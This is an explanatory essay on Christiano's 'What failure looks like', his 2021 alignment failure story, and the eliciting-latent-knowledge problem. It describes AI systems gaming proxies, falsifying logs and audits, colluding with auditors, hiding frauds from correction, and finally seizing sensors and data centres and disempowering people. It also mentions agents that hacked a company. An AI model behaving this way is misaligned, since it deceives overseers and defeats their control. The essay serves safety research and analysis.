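# From stories of failing metrics to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

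## Proxies, sensors and trained models

In 2019 and again in 2021, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote a story about a civilisation that hands more and more of its work to AI systems and loses sight of what is really going on. In the 2019 story, measurable goals displace the real ones. In the 2021 story, people install more and more sensors, until the sensors stop reflecting reality. In December 2021, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presented a technical problem in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and could fool the camera watching it. The problem, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is how to train the model to report its latent knowledge when the camera's picture is false. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally to make its predictions but does not state in its output.

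Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went on to the AI company OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team working on aligning language models, or getting them to act in line with human interests (Filan, 2021). The 2019 story dates from those years, as does the paper *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. Christiano led the research for the paper, according to METR's biographical page *Paul Christiano*. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, and announced it on 27 April 2021 (EA Forum, *Alignment Research Center*). ARC published the ELK report eight months later, with Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy as a co-author.

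The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still active and small, with five full-time researchers listed on its staff page, including Christiano and Winer. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) says ARC currently hopes to use facts about the algorithm a model has learned to estimate how often the model would behave catastrophically, even if no test has ever caught it doing so. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) gives the reason as a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

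### Training on a score

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. A developer trains it by running it on examples, scoring each output, and shifting the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. After enough repetitions of this procedure, called gradient descent, the model scores well. Nobody specifies how it should do this, and people often can't explain afterwards how it does.

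When the model acts (plays a game, steers a robot, edits files), researchers call the score a reward and the training reinforcement learning. The training makes actions that led to high reward more likely. The reward is a number that a program or person supplies. In chess, a program can work it out from the board, and winning is what the player wants. Most tasks have no such rule. There is no formula for a good summary of a report, for example, so people rate or compare samples of the model's behaviour. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The main model then trains against the predictions, which cost far less than asking a person every time. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, puts several steps between the reward and what people want. The evaluators see only part of what happened and may misjudge what they see, and the reward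 model only approximates their judgements.

The diamond problem depends on another way of using a score. Suppose an AI system runs a greenhouse by opening vents, switching lamps and dosing water, while the owner watches through a camera. A model called the predictor learns from past recordings to forecast what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. A reward model learns how highly the owner would rate a given video. The system then searches through many possible action sequences, forecasts the video for each, rates the forecasts, and carries out the sequence with the highest-rated forecast. Christiano and colleagues' vault works the same way. For simplicity, they suggest picturing a brute-force search through the sequences. A more realistic system would use learned shortcuts to find promising ones, but they think this leaves the basic picture unchanged.

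The owner can approve of a plan's predicted result without understanding the plan. This makes the method attractive, because the search can find plans that no gardener would have thought of or could follow. But the predictor forecasts video, so the plants enter the calculation only through their appearance on camera.

### How a proxy fails

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of the thing they want. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper by Neth, gives everyday examples such as test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. Proxies are useful because the real thing is hard to measure. Goodhart's law, a warning from economics named after the economist Charles Goodhart, states that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The law describes proxy failure, in which optimisation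 raises the proxy while the thing it stood for stops improving or gets worse.

This can happen when the metric leaves something out. Neth studies this case using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In the model, the state of the world is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature that matters. True value depends on all *n* features, but the proxy depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a lowest possible value.

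A simple example has two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True value is *x* + *y*, limited resources require 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. The best attainable state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. Suppose people start from *x* = *y* = 3, a total of 6, and maximise *x* alone as a proxy because beauty is hard to measure. Spare resources first let happiness rise to about 3.58 without any cut in beauty. This raises the total to about 6.58, so the proxy looks like a good one. After that, every further gain in happiness requires a cut in beauty. Happiness ends at about 4.25 and beauty at zero, so the total falls to about 4.25 even though the proxy has risen throughout.

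Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in general that if optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. That state can still be better than the starting one. Had the example started from *x* = *y* = 2, with a total of 4, the same process would have ended in a slight improvement, because beauty would have started at only 2 and cannot fall below zero. Neth therefore adds a condition. Maximising the proxy leaves the world worse than it started if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. The condition seems plausible for a world in which the unmeasured things matter a good deal. The result still concerns only where the process ends, not how soon the damage sets in.

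The remedy Neth finds most promising is to build the best available proxy, optimise it, and stop when things start getting worse. This requires that someone can tell when that happens.

People risk losing that ability when a proxy fails in a different way, through falsification of the record behind the metric. In the example above, happiness did rise, so the measurement was accurate but incomplete. Similarly, pupils drilled for a test can answer the test's questions, whatever else they have missed. But if a teacher corrects the answer sheets after hours, the sheets are not evidence that anybody has learned anything. A better test might help with the drilling, but it will not stop the teacher from correcting the answers.

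The line between incomplete and falsified metrics is not perfectly sharp. One could treat what the answer sheet shows as a feature of the world that people use as a proxy because it normally goes along with learning. Falsifying the sheet is then another case of optimizing a proxy until the correlation breaks. The distinction is still useful in practice, because an incomplete metric calls for measuring more things, while a falsified one calls for a way to tell whether a measurement is true.

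### Tampering with the sensor, seizing the reward

Sensor tampering is falsification of this kind by the system under evaluation. The system interferes with a camera, record or report so that it shows a good outcome regardless of what happened. In the greenhouse, one possible sequence of actions lowers a photograph of ripe tomatoes in front of the lens. The system can choose this sequence without any ill will, because the search ranks sequences by the predicted video and this one may rank highest. Christiano and colleagues also count people as sensors, such as an inspector who visits the site and reports what is there. In the worst case they consider, the AI systems incapacitate the inspector and write the report themselves.

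An older, related worry is wireheading, in which an agent manipulates its own reward signal. A greenhouse system would be wireheading if it overwrote the stored rating with the highest possible number, whereas the photograph leaves the rating procedure intact and gives it a false picture to rate. A system that rates its forecasts with its current reward model gains nothing from a plan to rewrite that model later, because the current model rates the plan. But the photograph easily fools the current model. A design can therefore remove the incentive for this kind of wireheading without removing the incentive for sensor tampering.

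### Outer alignment, inner alignment and the method to beat

Researchers classify the ways training can produce the wrong behaviour by where the fault lies. Outer alignment means training on an objective that people would be happy to see maximised. Rating the greenhouse by its video doesn't achieve this, because the highest-rated video may be the one showing the photograph.

Inner alignment means making the trained model pursue that objective and not another one that scored equally well in training. Suppose the owner gives up on video and rewards the system by the weight of the harvest, measured on scales it cannot reach, and that weight is all the owner cares about. In every training season, the tallest plants happened to bear the most fruit, so a model that steers for height earned the same reward as one that steers for weight. The next year, the owner plants a variety that grows tall and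 bears little. If training produced the model that steers for height, the owner gets tall plants with little fruit, even though there was nothing wrong with the objective.

A model may also end up pursuing the score itself. In its introduction to the lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), 80,000 Hours summarises Christiano's present view in roughly those terms, saying that current training methods produce models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat to get them.

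The last idea is that a safe training method must roughly match a capable but unsafe one in cost and performance. Having a botanist work through every plan before the system carries it out would be an easy way to make the greenhouse safer, but the botanist's hours are expensive, and the rule excludes every plan too complicated for a botanist to follow, which may include the best ones. A rival who skips the check grows more tomatoes for less money. The unsafe method used for comparison is called the unaligned benchmark, and in this example it is the planner without the botanist. Christiano and colleagues hold solutions to ELK to this standard. A solution may use only slightly more computation than training the benchmark, and ideally the extra computation would grow less than in proportion to the benchmark's. They worry that choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted results may work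 very well, which could create strong incentives to build such systems, and that somebody may deploy one despite the risks. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already proposed a similar standard, that training an aligned agent should bring no drawback in cost or performance, so that nobody has an incentive to build an unaligned one.

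## The 2019 story of measurable goals displacing real ones

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) is a short post about what happens if people keep building and using more capable AI without solving intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Christiano thought failure would probably look more ordinary than the stereotypical AI catastrophe, in which one powerful, malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. In his account, companies, police forces and governments adopt AI because it is useful, and people gradually lose their say in where society is going. Part I, "You get what you measure", is about measurable proxies for real goals, and Part II is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

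### From trial and error to loss of control

Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or they can build a model of Bob's behaviour and search for actions that lead to a vote for Alice. Both methods suit any goal that is easy to measure over a short period. Christiano thinks trial and error can't help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, given the kind of society he wants. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well, and they need some of that understanding to know what to learn from new data.

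*What failure looks like* gives five pairs of goals that differ in this way:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what they know |
| Higher reported life satisfaction | A better life |
| Fewer reported crimes | Less crime |
| More wealth on paper | More real control over resources |

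The goals on the left are already easier to pursue. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search vast spaces of possible actions, as long as they can score the results. Human reasoning gets no comparable boost. At present, people strongly influence where society goes by thinking and talking about the future they want. In the story, that influence shrinks relative to that of automated optimisation, even as the optimisation makes people richer.

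Some readers doubted this step. Tobias Baumann, in a comment on Christiano's post, pointed out that human organisations already chase what is easy to measure, and that a general intelligence should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals as well. Christiano agreed that the weakness was not a necessary feature of AI. He was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with machine learning, which largely comes down to trying many things and repeating what works, or choosing the action with the best predicted result. He thought getting past that would in some sense require solving alignment. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, expected people to use AI to improve their own reasoning as the systems got better, so that human reasoning would not stay as weak as it is in the story. Whether that happens depends a lot on whether people can tell good help with reasoning from bad. If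 developers train an assistant on whether users feel better informed, they are again training on an easily measured goal, like those in the left-hand column of the table.

In the story, the proxies people adopt work for a while and then stop tracking the goals they stand for. Companies deliver value to consumers, as measured by profit, until most of the profit comes from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors try to use their gains to change the world and end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, and eventually the laws seem to do so because the public can no longer perceive the problems.

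### Fewer thefts or fewer reports

Christiano's other example is law enforcement. A hypothetical town illustrates how a single incentive can produce both the good phase and the bad one. The town has 1,000 thefts a year. Victims report 60% of them, so the police record 600. The council rewards the police for reducing that figure, and every year it adds one more permanent grant to their budget.

A grant can pay for patrols, which prevent 300 thefts a year. A second set of patrols would prevent only 50 more, because the first already covers the worst streets. A grant can instead pay for an obstacle to reporting, such as a longer form or a phone line that nobody answers. Each obstacle lowers the reporting rate by ten percentage points. Patrols and obstacles both work only while the police keep paying for them.

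| Year | What the grants pay for | Thefts | Share reported | Reported thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| 1 | Patrols | 700 | 60% | 420 |
| 2 | Patrols, one obstacle | 700 | 50% | 350 |
| 3 | Patrols, two obstacles | 700 | 40% | 280 |
| 4 | Four obstacles | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

In year 1, patrols are the better choice because they reduce reported thefts to 420, whereas an obstacle would have reduced them to 500. Anyone who checked the scheme at this point would correctly call it a success.

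In year 2, more patrols would prevent 50 thefts, 30 of which victims would have reported. An obstacle to reporting removes 70 reports, so the police choose the obstacle, and they choose another the next year. Each obstacle also reduces how much prevention improves the score. Preventing ten thefts improves it by six when victims report 60% of thefts, but by only four when they report 40%. By year 4 the police get the best score by giving up patrols altogether. Keeping them and adding a third obstacle would leave 210 reported thefts, while spending all four grants on obstacles leaves 200. Reported thefts have fallen by two-thirds, but the town has as many thefts as it had at the start.

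The aim is the same in year 4 as in year 1, but the easiest way to achieve it has changed. Police officers relying on their own ideas might have kept to patrols for decades, out of decency or because nobody thought of the alternatives. A search through thousands of tactics, scored only by reported thefts, would find the obstacles to reporting much sooner.

*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) discusses CompStat, a real case with some of these features. US police departments use CompStat to track crime and police activity, and it affects officers' pay and promotion. By Clarke's account, it made cities much safer at first but later led to widespread under-reporting of crime. One year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they deserve some caution. Even if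 they are right, the proxy exaggerated a real improvement, which is closer to year 2 of the example than to year 4.

### Patching the proxies

Christiano expects people to notice such failures for a while and to respond by improving the proxies and adding ad hoc restrictions. The council in the example might survey residents about thefts and reward the police for good survey results instead. The police could then persuade residents that they had probably mislaid their missing bicycles. The council could ban that too, but every such fix requires someone who understands how the police are currently gaming the measure.

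As the system becomes more complex, finding patches becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning and also requires trial and error. The council might buy an AI system to design safeguards, but this system needs its own score, perhaps the share of residents who say they trust the crime figures. The repairs are then guided by an easily measured goal too, although possibly over a longer timescale.

Finally, large-scale attempts at correction are opposed by what Christiano calls "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". For example, removing the obstacles to reporting theft would raise the number of reported thefts, so any system optimising for fewer reports does better if the reform fails.

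There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people vaguely sense it, and populist movements push for reform without a clear idea of what to change. A state that slows down falls behind its rivals. Educated opinion is divided, because people really are getting richer for a while and the AI systems' goals aren't obviously worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Christiano describes the result as "going out with a whimper".

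Christiano gives little detail on why people couldn't turn back later, which Clarke tries to supply. Clarke thinks a correction would be delayed because individual firms and police departments do better in the short run by using the systems, people who profit from them lobby against restrictions, and it is unclear whether anything is wrong. Two other pressures could make the situation permanent. First, people could become dependent on AI as they stop learning the skills it has taken over. Clarke compares this to electricity, which probably nobody would switch off even if research showed that using it would make the distant future worse. Second, the AI systems could resist. Christiano stressed this when he spoke to Filan in 2021, saying that people would have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, and it could simply stop them from undoing the change.

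### Metrics and institutions without cameras

Part I of the post is about metrics such as profit and reported crime, which are corrupted by social means such as suppressing complaints, hiding failures and telling convincing stories. Some of this already falsifies the record, since a police force that suppresses complaints destroys evidence as well as neglecting things that nobody counts. Neither part of the post mentions cameras or other physical sensors.

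Sensors came up only in the comments, where Carl Shulman reminded Christiano of his earlier description of an unaligned benchmark that corrupts its sensors. Christiano replied that he didn't think this was the most likely failure. He argued that most ways of corrupting a sensor involve stages with hints of tampering, which a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but quite late. In the failure he had in mind, the videos still look fine after things have gone wrong, and noticing the problem requires understanding facts too complicated for humans. He also thought people would more likely than not solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

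### Systems that seek influence

In Part II, the problem is that training searches through many possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence for its own purposes will score well too, because a good score is a way to get influence. Tests for good behaviour don't easily remove such systems, since looking harmless is their best strategy for passing. They make themselves useful until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation, and at that point they have more to gain from seizing control than from cooperating. The collapse, which Christiano calls "going out with a bang", might begin during a war or a cyberattack, or when military leaders give an order and nobody carries it out. Unlike in Part I, people don't reliably get even what they measure. The difference between the two parts roughly follows the distinction between outer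 and inner alignment, although Christiano says there is no clean line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all.

### Narrow tools or capable agents

Part I is easy to read as a story about narrow tools, such as a policing program or a news feed that only pushes up its own number. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) summarises the argument in terms of "special-purpose AI". An essay from January 2021 read it similarly and argued that the story then doesn't work. To stop surveys from revealing police failures while people are trying to find out the truth, a system has to plan over long periods and take account of many things that nobody measures, which requires something close to human-level general reasoning. But a system with such abilities could probably also learn to follow vague instructions, as people do, which leaves unexplained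 why it would be stuck with easily measured goals. If the explanation is that it learned the wrong goals and resists correction, the danger is the familiar one of a misaligned agent.

Donald Hobson had made a related point under Christiano's post. A system that learns by trial and error might well try making crime-report forms longer, but people would quickly see what it was doing. They would have to patch it many times before it arrived at a trick they couldn't detect.

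Christiano replied to the 2021 essay that he hadn't meant to distinguish narrow tools from agents. He said the systems in Part I also have a detailed understanding of the world. In his account, the developers, not the systems, work by trial and error, because they don't understand how the systems work and can only choose among them by measured results. The essay's author then removed the section from one forum's copy and left it in another with a note that he no longer fully endorsed it.

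They still disagreed about how a model's goals would carry over from training to longer and less familiar tasks. The critic distinguished the quick feedback used in training from the slower, more thorough checks people make once a system is in use. Thousands of researchers might spend years studying the effects of a powerful system, and a system never trained on their findings would have had little practice at fooling them. Christiano thought that developers would also select systems that do well on the thorough checks. More importantly, both kinds of feedback depend on how things look to people. A model that has learned to produce results people rate highly can pass both without doing what they want. Christiano was unsure how often training would produce such a model. He put the chance of a benign outcome, if people really tried, somewhere between a quarter and three-quarters.

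In a later clarification, which a commenter quotes under the original post, Christiano treats the catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" (Part I) as a subset or framing of misaligned power-seeking, which he considers "the main way the problem is locked in". This fits Clarke's comparison of narrow and general systems. A narrow policing system that minimises complaints by the end of each day might give better protection to people who don't complain. It wouldn't run a long campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless, or cut funding for research into better goals, as a more general system could. So narrow systems could produce the early part of the story, where proxies stop tracking the real goals and people patch them, but a permanent loss of control is hard to reach without capable systems that resist correction.

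But some argue that the systems don't have to want power. They say that training on human approval already rewards deceiving the evaluators, and that AI systems that gain power by deception would spread because they make more money, whatever their goals. Christiano, who doesn't picture a single AI scheming alone, says in a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, that the most likely risk scenarios involve a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

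Readers also disagreed about how bad the world of Part I is. In *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion*, Pace (2020) describes a world where crime continues and people live miserable lives while every metric improves, though he warns that most of his mistakes are probably in the concrete details he added. Clarke thinks Christiano had something milder in mind, a world better than today's in which human values have only a small influence on the long-term future. Shulman complained that Christiano's post made readers forget about robot armies. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow the period Part I describes, perhaps after about a year, and called Part I misleading in this respect. He had focused on the period before the takeover because he thought it was the last time people could still do something.

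### Three objections

The critique from December 2019 begins with a historical precedent, the simplex algorithm, which the mathematician George Dantzig invented in the late 1940s. It efficiently finds the best solution to problems with linear constraints. Dantzig later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he went back to a common-sense diet. The critic thinks people normally apply a new method too widely, notice where it gives the wrong answers, and stop, usually without much harm. Someone in 1950 could have worried that computers would make people forget about love, honour and justice because nobody can calculate them, but that hasn't happened.

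One reply was that Part I concerns a world in which AI runs most of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, which has little precedent. Another was that Dantzig's computer only gave advice, so he could read the answer and decline to drink the vinegar. The systems in Part I act with some independence and may do harm before people realise it. The vinegar was also an obvious mistake, whereas in the police example the first year is a real success and the later years look like more of the same.

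Clarke offers different precedents, in which people did gradually lose control. The closest is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools, and each tribe had good reason to trade, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade made Māori richer at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. By 1872 they had substantial control over a country where only Māori had lived a century earlier. This is a good answer to the claim that people always stop in time. But the British were capable agents with their own aims, so the case supports the power-seeking reading of Part I much better than the idea that a bad metric is enough.

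The critique next objects that there was no sign of the story coming true. If the decline is gradual, it should show up long before AI reaches human level, and by the end of the 2010s machine learning was already in wide use. One reply at the time was that AI still had very little economic impact, and that existing worries about biased algorithms were early evidence, since nobody can measure fairness directly. Clarke likewise cites predictive policing, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that recommendation algorithms make users' politics more extreme because extreme users click more predictably. Shah wasn't convinced by the policing example, because people might choose a biased algorithm even after careful thought if the alternative is biased officers, higher costs and more crime. Zvi Mowshowitz thought that the story already described current events, and that the problem was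 bad even before machine learning. None of this is conclusive. The story predicts that the indicators will keep improving, so the lack of visible trouble is weaker evidence against it than usual, but that also makes the story difficult to test.

The last objection is that there is no clear reason to worry more about measurability than about the other limits of machine learning. Deep learning also needs large amounts of data, for instance, so it might advance microeconomics much faster than macroeconomics, where there are at most a few hundred data points on a country's GDP. It also seemed bad at learning about causes. One could tell a story of disaster about each of these limits. The reply was that progress would probably overcome the others, and that getting models to do what people mean, not just what they measure, was the problem most likely to remain unsolved. Another difference is that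 people can see when a model with too little data has made bad forecasts, whereas a model that has optimised the wrong measure does well on the measure they would use to check it.

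## The 2021 story of ever more sensors and their final failure

If a model can do well on the measure people would use to check it, the natural response is to check more thoroughly. Christiano's April 2021 post *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes a society that does this conscientiously. It penalises every fraud it discovers and keeps adding cameras and audits, and life improves by every indicator. Eventually machines take over the cameras and the records, and people end up dead or powerless without any report of trouble.

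Christiano didn't mean this as a forecast. He had written it some months earlier, and a similar story by Andrew Critch, which put more weight on coordination failures, reminded him to post it. In the story, he said, alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. Inner alignment turns out to be a surprisingly small problem, so the models do try to make things look good to people, which is what their training rewarded. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these points, meaning he saw roughly a 10 to 20% chance of things going at least that far in that direction. He gave no figure for all of them together.

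### From judging plans to judging results

The story begins with a boom in which machine learning runs factories, warehouses and shipping, helps design the robots for new factories, and invests money based on audits that other AI systems prepare. People find this exciting and can still understand it.

Then the work becomes too complicated to judge. Factory owners can't tell why one robot design is better than another, because they don't know what the robots are doing or how a design trades quality against cost. Investors hear arguments that rest on strange forecasts, such as how the price of electricity will change. Nobody in the military understands what would happen in a war with billions of drones. Because people can't tell a good plan from a bad one, there is little point in training systems to produce plans that look good to them, so they train the systems on results. Owners look at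 whether customers like the product, investors look at their account balances, and generals look at whether American cities come through simulated wars unharmed. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano compares this to selecting an organism by how well it does, regardless of how it makes decisions.

Next, an AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and the client finds out when trying to withdraw it. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and produces an excellent quarterly report that isn't backed by any revenue. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt its outgoing communications to make everything appear fine.

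One reader objected that an AI wouldn't be stupid enough to confuse a measurement with the thing measured. Christiano replied that the systems in the story understand the difference clearly. He compared them to people, who want love, friendship and play even though they know these are poor approximations to having many descendants.

### Penalties and the frauds that survive them

These failures aren't hard to fix. If an investment later turns out to be a fraud, the adviser gets a large negative reward, and the data contains enough past frauds for models to learn from. When someone corrects an audit, the corrected figures go into training along with a penalty. Generals watch the city by satellite instead of relying only on messages from it. The systems learn to treat today's figures as a clue to the real goal, which now includes making sure nothing looks suspicious next year.

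Suppose a factory system scores 10 for honest work, 15 for a fraud that nobody discovers, and −100 for a fraud that somebody does. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the fraud scores 15 − 115*p* on average, which beats honest work only if *p* is below about 4.3%. Raising the penalty to −1,000 lowers the limit to about 0.5%, so only very well hidden frauds still score better than honest work. But a plan that makes discovery impossible has *p* = 0, so it scores 15 however large the penalty is.

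Christiano gave Filan an example of how training might lead to such a plan. An AI system runs a company's warehouses from a data centre. Figures on delivery times flow back to the data centre, where developers use them, perhaps months later, to train the system further. The system replaces the figures with false ones that show faster deliveries. Eventually someone notices and corrects the record, so the training data now contains an example in which tampering received a very low score. The system may learn from this example to concentrate on deliveries and leave the figures alone, but the example also fits the lesson that if it tampers with the figures, it must never let anyone put a correction into the training data.

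*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* gives a scale of such tricks, from flattering the evaluator to writing code that interferes with the tests, creating false logs, and compromising a server so that an engineer who investigates remotely finds nothing wrong. At the far end, AI systems disempower humanity and nobody can revise the scores afterwards. Christiano doesn't expect systems to move step by step along this scale, because any trick that people catch and penalise is a mistake even if the only goal is a high score. He thinks systems would probably make some of these mistakes and then either stop misbehaving or misbehave only when nobody would find out. He didn't know which gradient descent would produce.

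The early incidents are therefore valuable as warnings, but training on them may stop the warnings without removing their cause. Christiano thought laboratories would probably get fairly compelling evidence if the problem was real. He was less sure that people would act on it, and expected them to carry on even if a language model threatened to murder a user's family. More recently, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the ELK report who now works at METR, helped to investigate the incident. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* (2026) includes the remark that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". People discovered the hack, as they had the frauds at the start of the story. They can train against what they found, but they then need a way to tell whether the training removed the behaviour or taught the agents to hide it.

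### Machines build the sensors

In the story, people use penalties and also audit the auditors. AI systems forecast the readings of a great many sensors, so that people can spot a plan with suspicious consequences before it is carried out. If someone threatens an auditor, the camera in the auditor's office records it, and if someone corrupts the link to that camera, a hundred others are still recording.

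Drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without being traceable to a legally responsible person, so every city needs automated defences. New regulations then make attacks easier to trace. People don't understand how the regulations work, but they can see that there are many more cameras and some complicated bookkeeping, and that whoever sends a drone to do damage will have to pay for it. In effect, harming people now lowers the reward of every AI system in the world, through mechanisms that other AI systems build and maintain. Treaties between states work in much the same way, in that people can't say what the treaties do but can tell that nobody is dying.

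This is a real achievement, but it depends on the sensors failing independently. Ten cameras that each miss an intruder half the time would then all miss the same intruder only about once in a thousand times. But if the same machines designed all ten cameras and also run the network that carries the pictures, a single fault can blind them all, and adding ninety more cameras to that network won't help.

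People could ask an AI system to design better sensors, but they would have to score its designs using things they can already measure. Suppose a city commissions a new kind of camera. The city can check whether the camera agrees with the old ones and whether it catches staged intrusions. The score would not rise if the camera could reveal a harm nobody has thought of, or fall if it had a hidden weakness. Christiano thinks sensors get better only when people recognise a good new idea for extending what they can observe, or anticipate a problem by thinking about it. This process was always slow, and by the end of the story it is hopelessly slow compared with the automated world.

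Some readers thought engineering would constrain designs more than the story suggests. They argued that a car is still a box with wheels, and that a machine gun hidden in the steering wheel would add weight and cost. One thought the AI would more likely leave out a piece of structure because no crash test requires it, and that a company could discover the omission and have a new design within a week. Christiano replied that reports on performance are the kind of understanding that worries him. He said they reveal little about risks to the system as a whole, and that efforts to reduce near misses may just turn them into catastrophes.

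For a while people still understand enough to shut the new factories down and let experts work out what is going on. But a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can show it good forecasts of this. Meanwhile people get beautiful new homes and excellent products, and nobody can point to any harm. When a reader suggested using AI negotiators at this point to broker an international halt, Christiano agreed that it was feasible and said it might be the easiest way to avoid the failure.

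He described a similar loss of control to Filan. He imagined a rich person who has a fortune on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but nothing ever seems to happen. The person can't find out what is going on or whom to hold accountable.

### When every alarm sounds the same

Some AI systems in the story work as watchdogs. At first they explain why some development could cause serious trouble later, and people understand the explanation and change course. But people train the watchdogs to look for frightening stories, and a model trained that way will always find some. Eventually people can't tell the real stories from the bogus ones. To investigate a warning, they can use AI auditors that report no problem, or more sceptical ones that always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand.

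Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 factories are dangerous. An early watchdog warns about 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones, which gives 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. An alarm then raises the chance that a factory is dangerous from 1% to about 15%, and people can examine the watchdog's explanation to find out more. If a watchdog warns about every factory, or an auditor clears every factory, the chance stays at 1%, and people learn nothing by adding more watchdogs or auditors like these.

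People can visit a factory and take it apart, but they find only large numbers of robots and components that they don't understand. They can follow a machine along the supply chain without learning what it is for. To find out whether the factory makes widgets or weapons, they have to ask another AI system, whose judgements have by then been shaped by the same goal of avoiding any report of trouble.

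### A breakdown that leaves no trace

The defences work against anything people could see. If machines were going to seize power and cause a visible disaster, it would appear in the forecasts and people would prevent it. Christiano assumes there is basically no chance of such a disaster, so the remaining risk is from disasters that never appear on a sensor.

An older text of his, which Carl Shulman quoted in the comments on *What failure looks like*, explains why a capable system would tamper with the sensors. There are far fewer constraints on what reaches a sensor than on what the world is like, so it is much easier to make the world look excellent on the sensors than to make it excellent. The tampering can also be very hard to see in a plan. For example, the system might cooperate with an outside attacker who corrupts the sensor, or put a copy of itself on another server to organise the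 attack.

At the end of the 2021 story, the machines that build the sensor networks deliberately leave weaknesses that an attacker can exploit if it also keeps up the appearance that all is well. Machines disrupt communications and destroy sensors too quickly for anyone to detect. They seize the data centres, replace the training data with images of perfect news forever, and stop or kill anyone who would intervene. Asked how bad this was supposed to be, Christiano said two outcomes were most likely. Either people die as a side effect of the attack on the sensors, since killing them is probably the easiest way to deal with them, or the AI systems set aside a tiny share of their resources to keep people alive and happy, but without power.

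### Why no inspector exposes the plot

A global seizure of the cameras needs the cooperation, or at least the silence, of a huge number of AI systems. Christiano thought these systems would constantly compete, as those marketing McDonald's and Burger King would. So one commenter asked why some inspecting AI wouldn't expose the plot to earn an enormous reward. This is the strongest objection to the story, because it relies on the same incentives as the rest of the story.

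Christiano accepted that the objection would succeed if people could understand the evidence. In that case they wouldn't even need rivalry between AI systems, since they could train some systems to explain the risks. The plot therefore has to consist of plans that don't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. It might involve tiny machines with complicated behaviour, or interactions between computer systems that nobody can work out. An experiment to settle the matter might be far too expensive. The plans might also create new AI systems that work differently from the old ones, so people could only forecast how they will behave. Without evidence they can follow, people can't assess the inspector's report any more than they can the other alarms, so it earns no reward.

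This answers the objection, but it makes the plot very demanding. Even if the machines' plan is complicated, anybody could understand the evidence of a single false picture that someone can check by walking to the site. The machines have to avoid every such slip until they can stop the person who goes to look. Christiano named the lack of understandable evidence as one of the main ways the story is more pessimistic than his own expectations. He thought AI systems would more likely solve alignment, or help people move to some safer arrangement, in the years before things became so hard to follow.

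*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* gives another reason an inspector might keep quiet. As long as a takeover can't succeed, each system does best by behaving well, because other systems would oppose it or alert people. Once the systems could succeed together, it makes sense for each to join if the others will. This resembles a coup, in which everyone stays loyal until enough people expect the government to fall. A war could set off a takeover by making it harder for people to notice problems and respond. In the comments on the 2021 story, Christiano had no firm view on whether the systems would coordinate explicitly. He thought many of them, with different goals, would prefer a world in which people are deceived, and would tend to bring it about for that reason.

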